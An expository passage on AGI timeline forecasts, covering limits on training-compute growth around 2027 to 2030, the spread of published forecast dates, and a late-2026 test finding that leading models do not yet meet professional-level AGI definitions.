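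Many forecasts treat the years around 2030 as a turning point. Crox thought developers could sustain the recent growth in training compute only until about then, because the next generation of data centres would cost each of them hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI expects growth from longer training runs to end sooner, around 2027, when the largest runs should reach about nine months. Longer runs make little economic sense, since better chips and methods appear in the meantime. On this view, AGI either arrives fairly soon or becomes less likely in each later year, a pattern that a single median date doesn't show.

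Published forecasts still give widely different dates. Alexander describes a range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with the later dates mostly from people who expect current methods to fail. Cotra had moved her forecast to 2040 by 2022. Crox's scenarios gave dates from 2026 to about 2035, although they all used the same model.

People now also disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the start of an "AGI era". In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. If the test was fair, these models don't meet Davidson's definition of AGI, which requires AI to match human professionals on every cognitive task. A looser definition might not require a model to pass these tasks, which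 all came from a single research institute.
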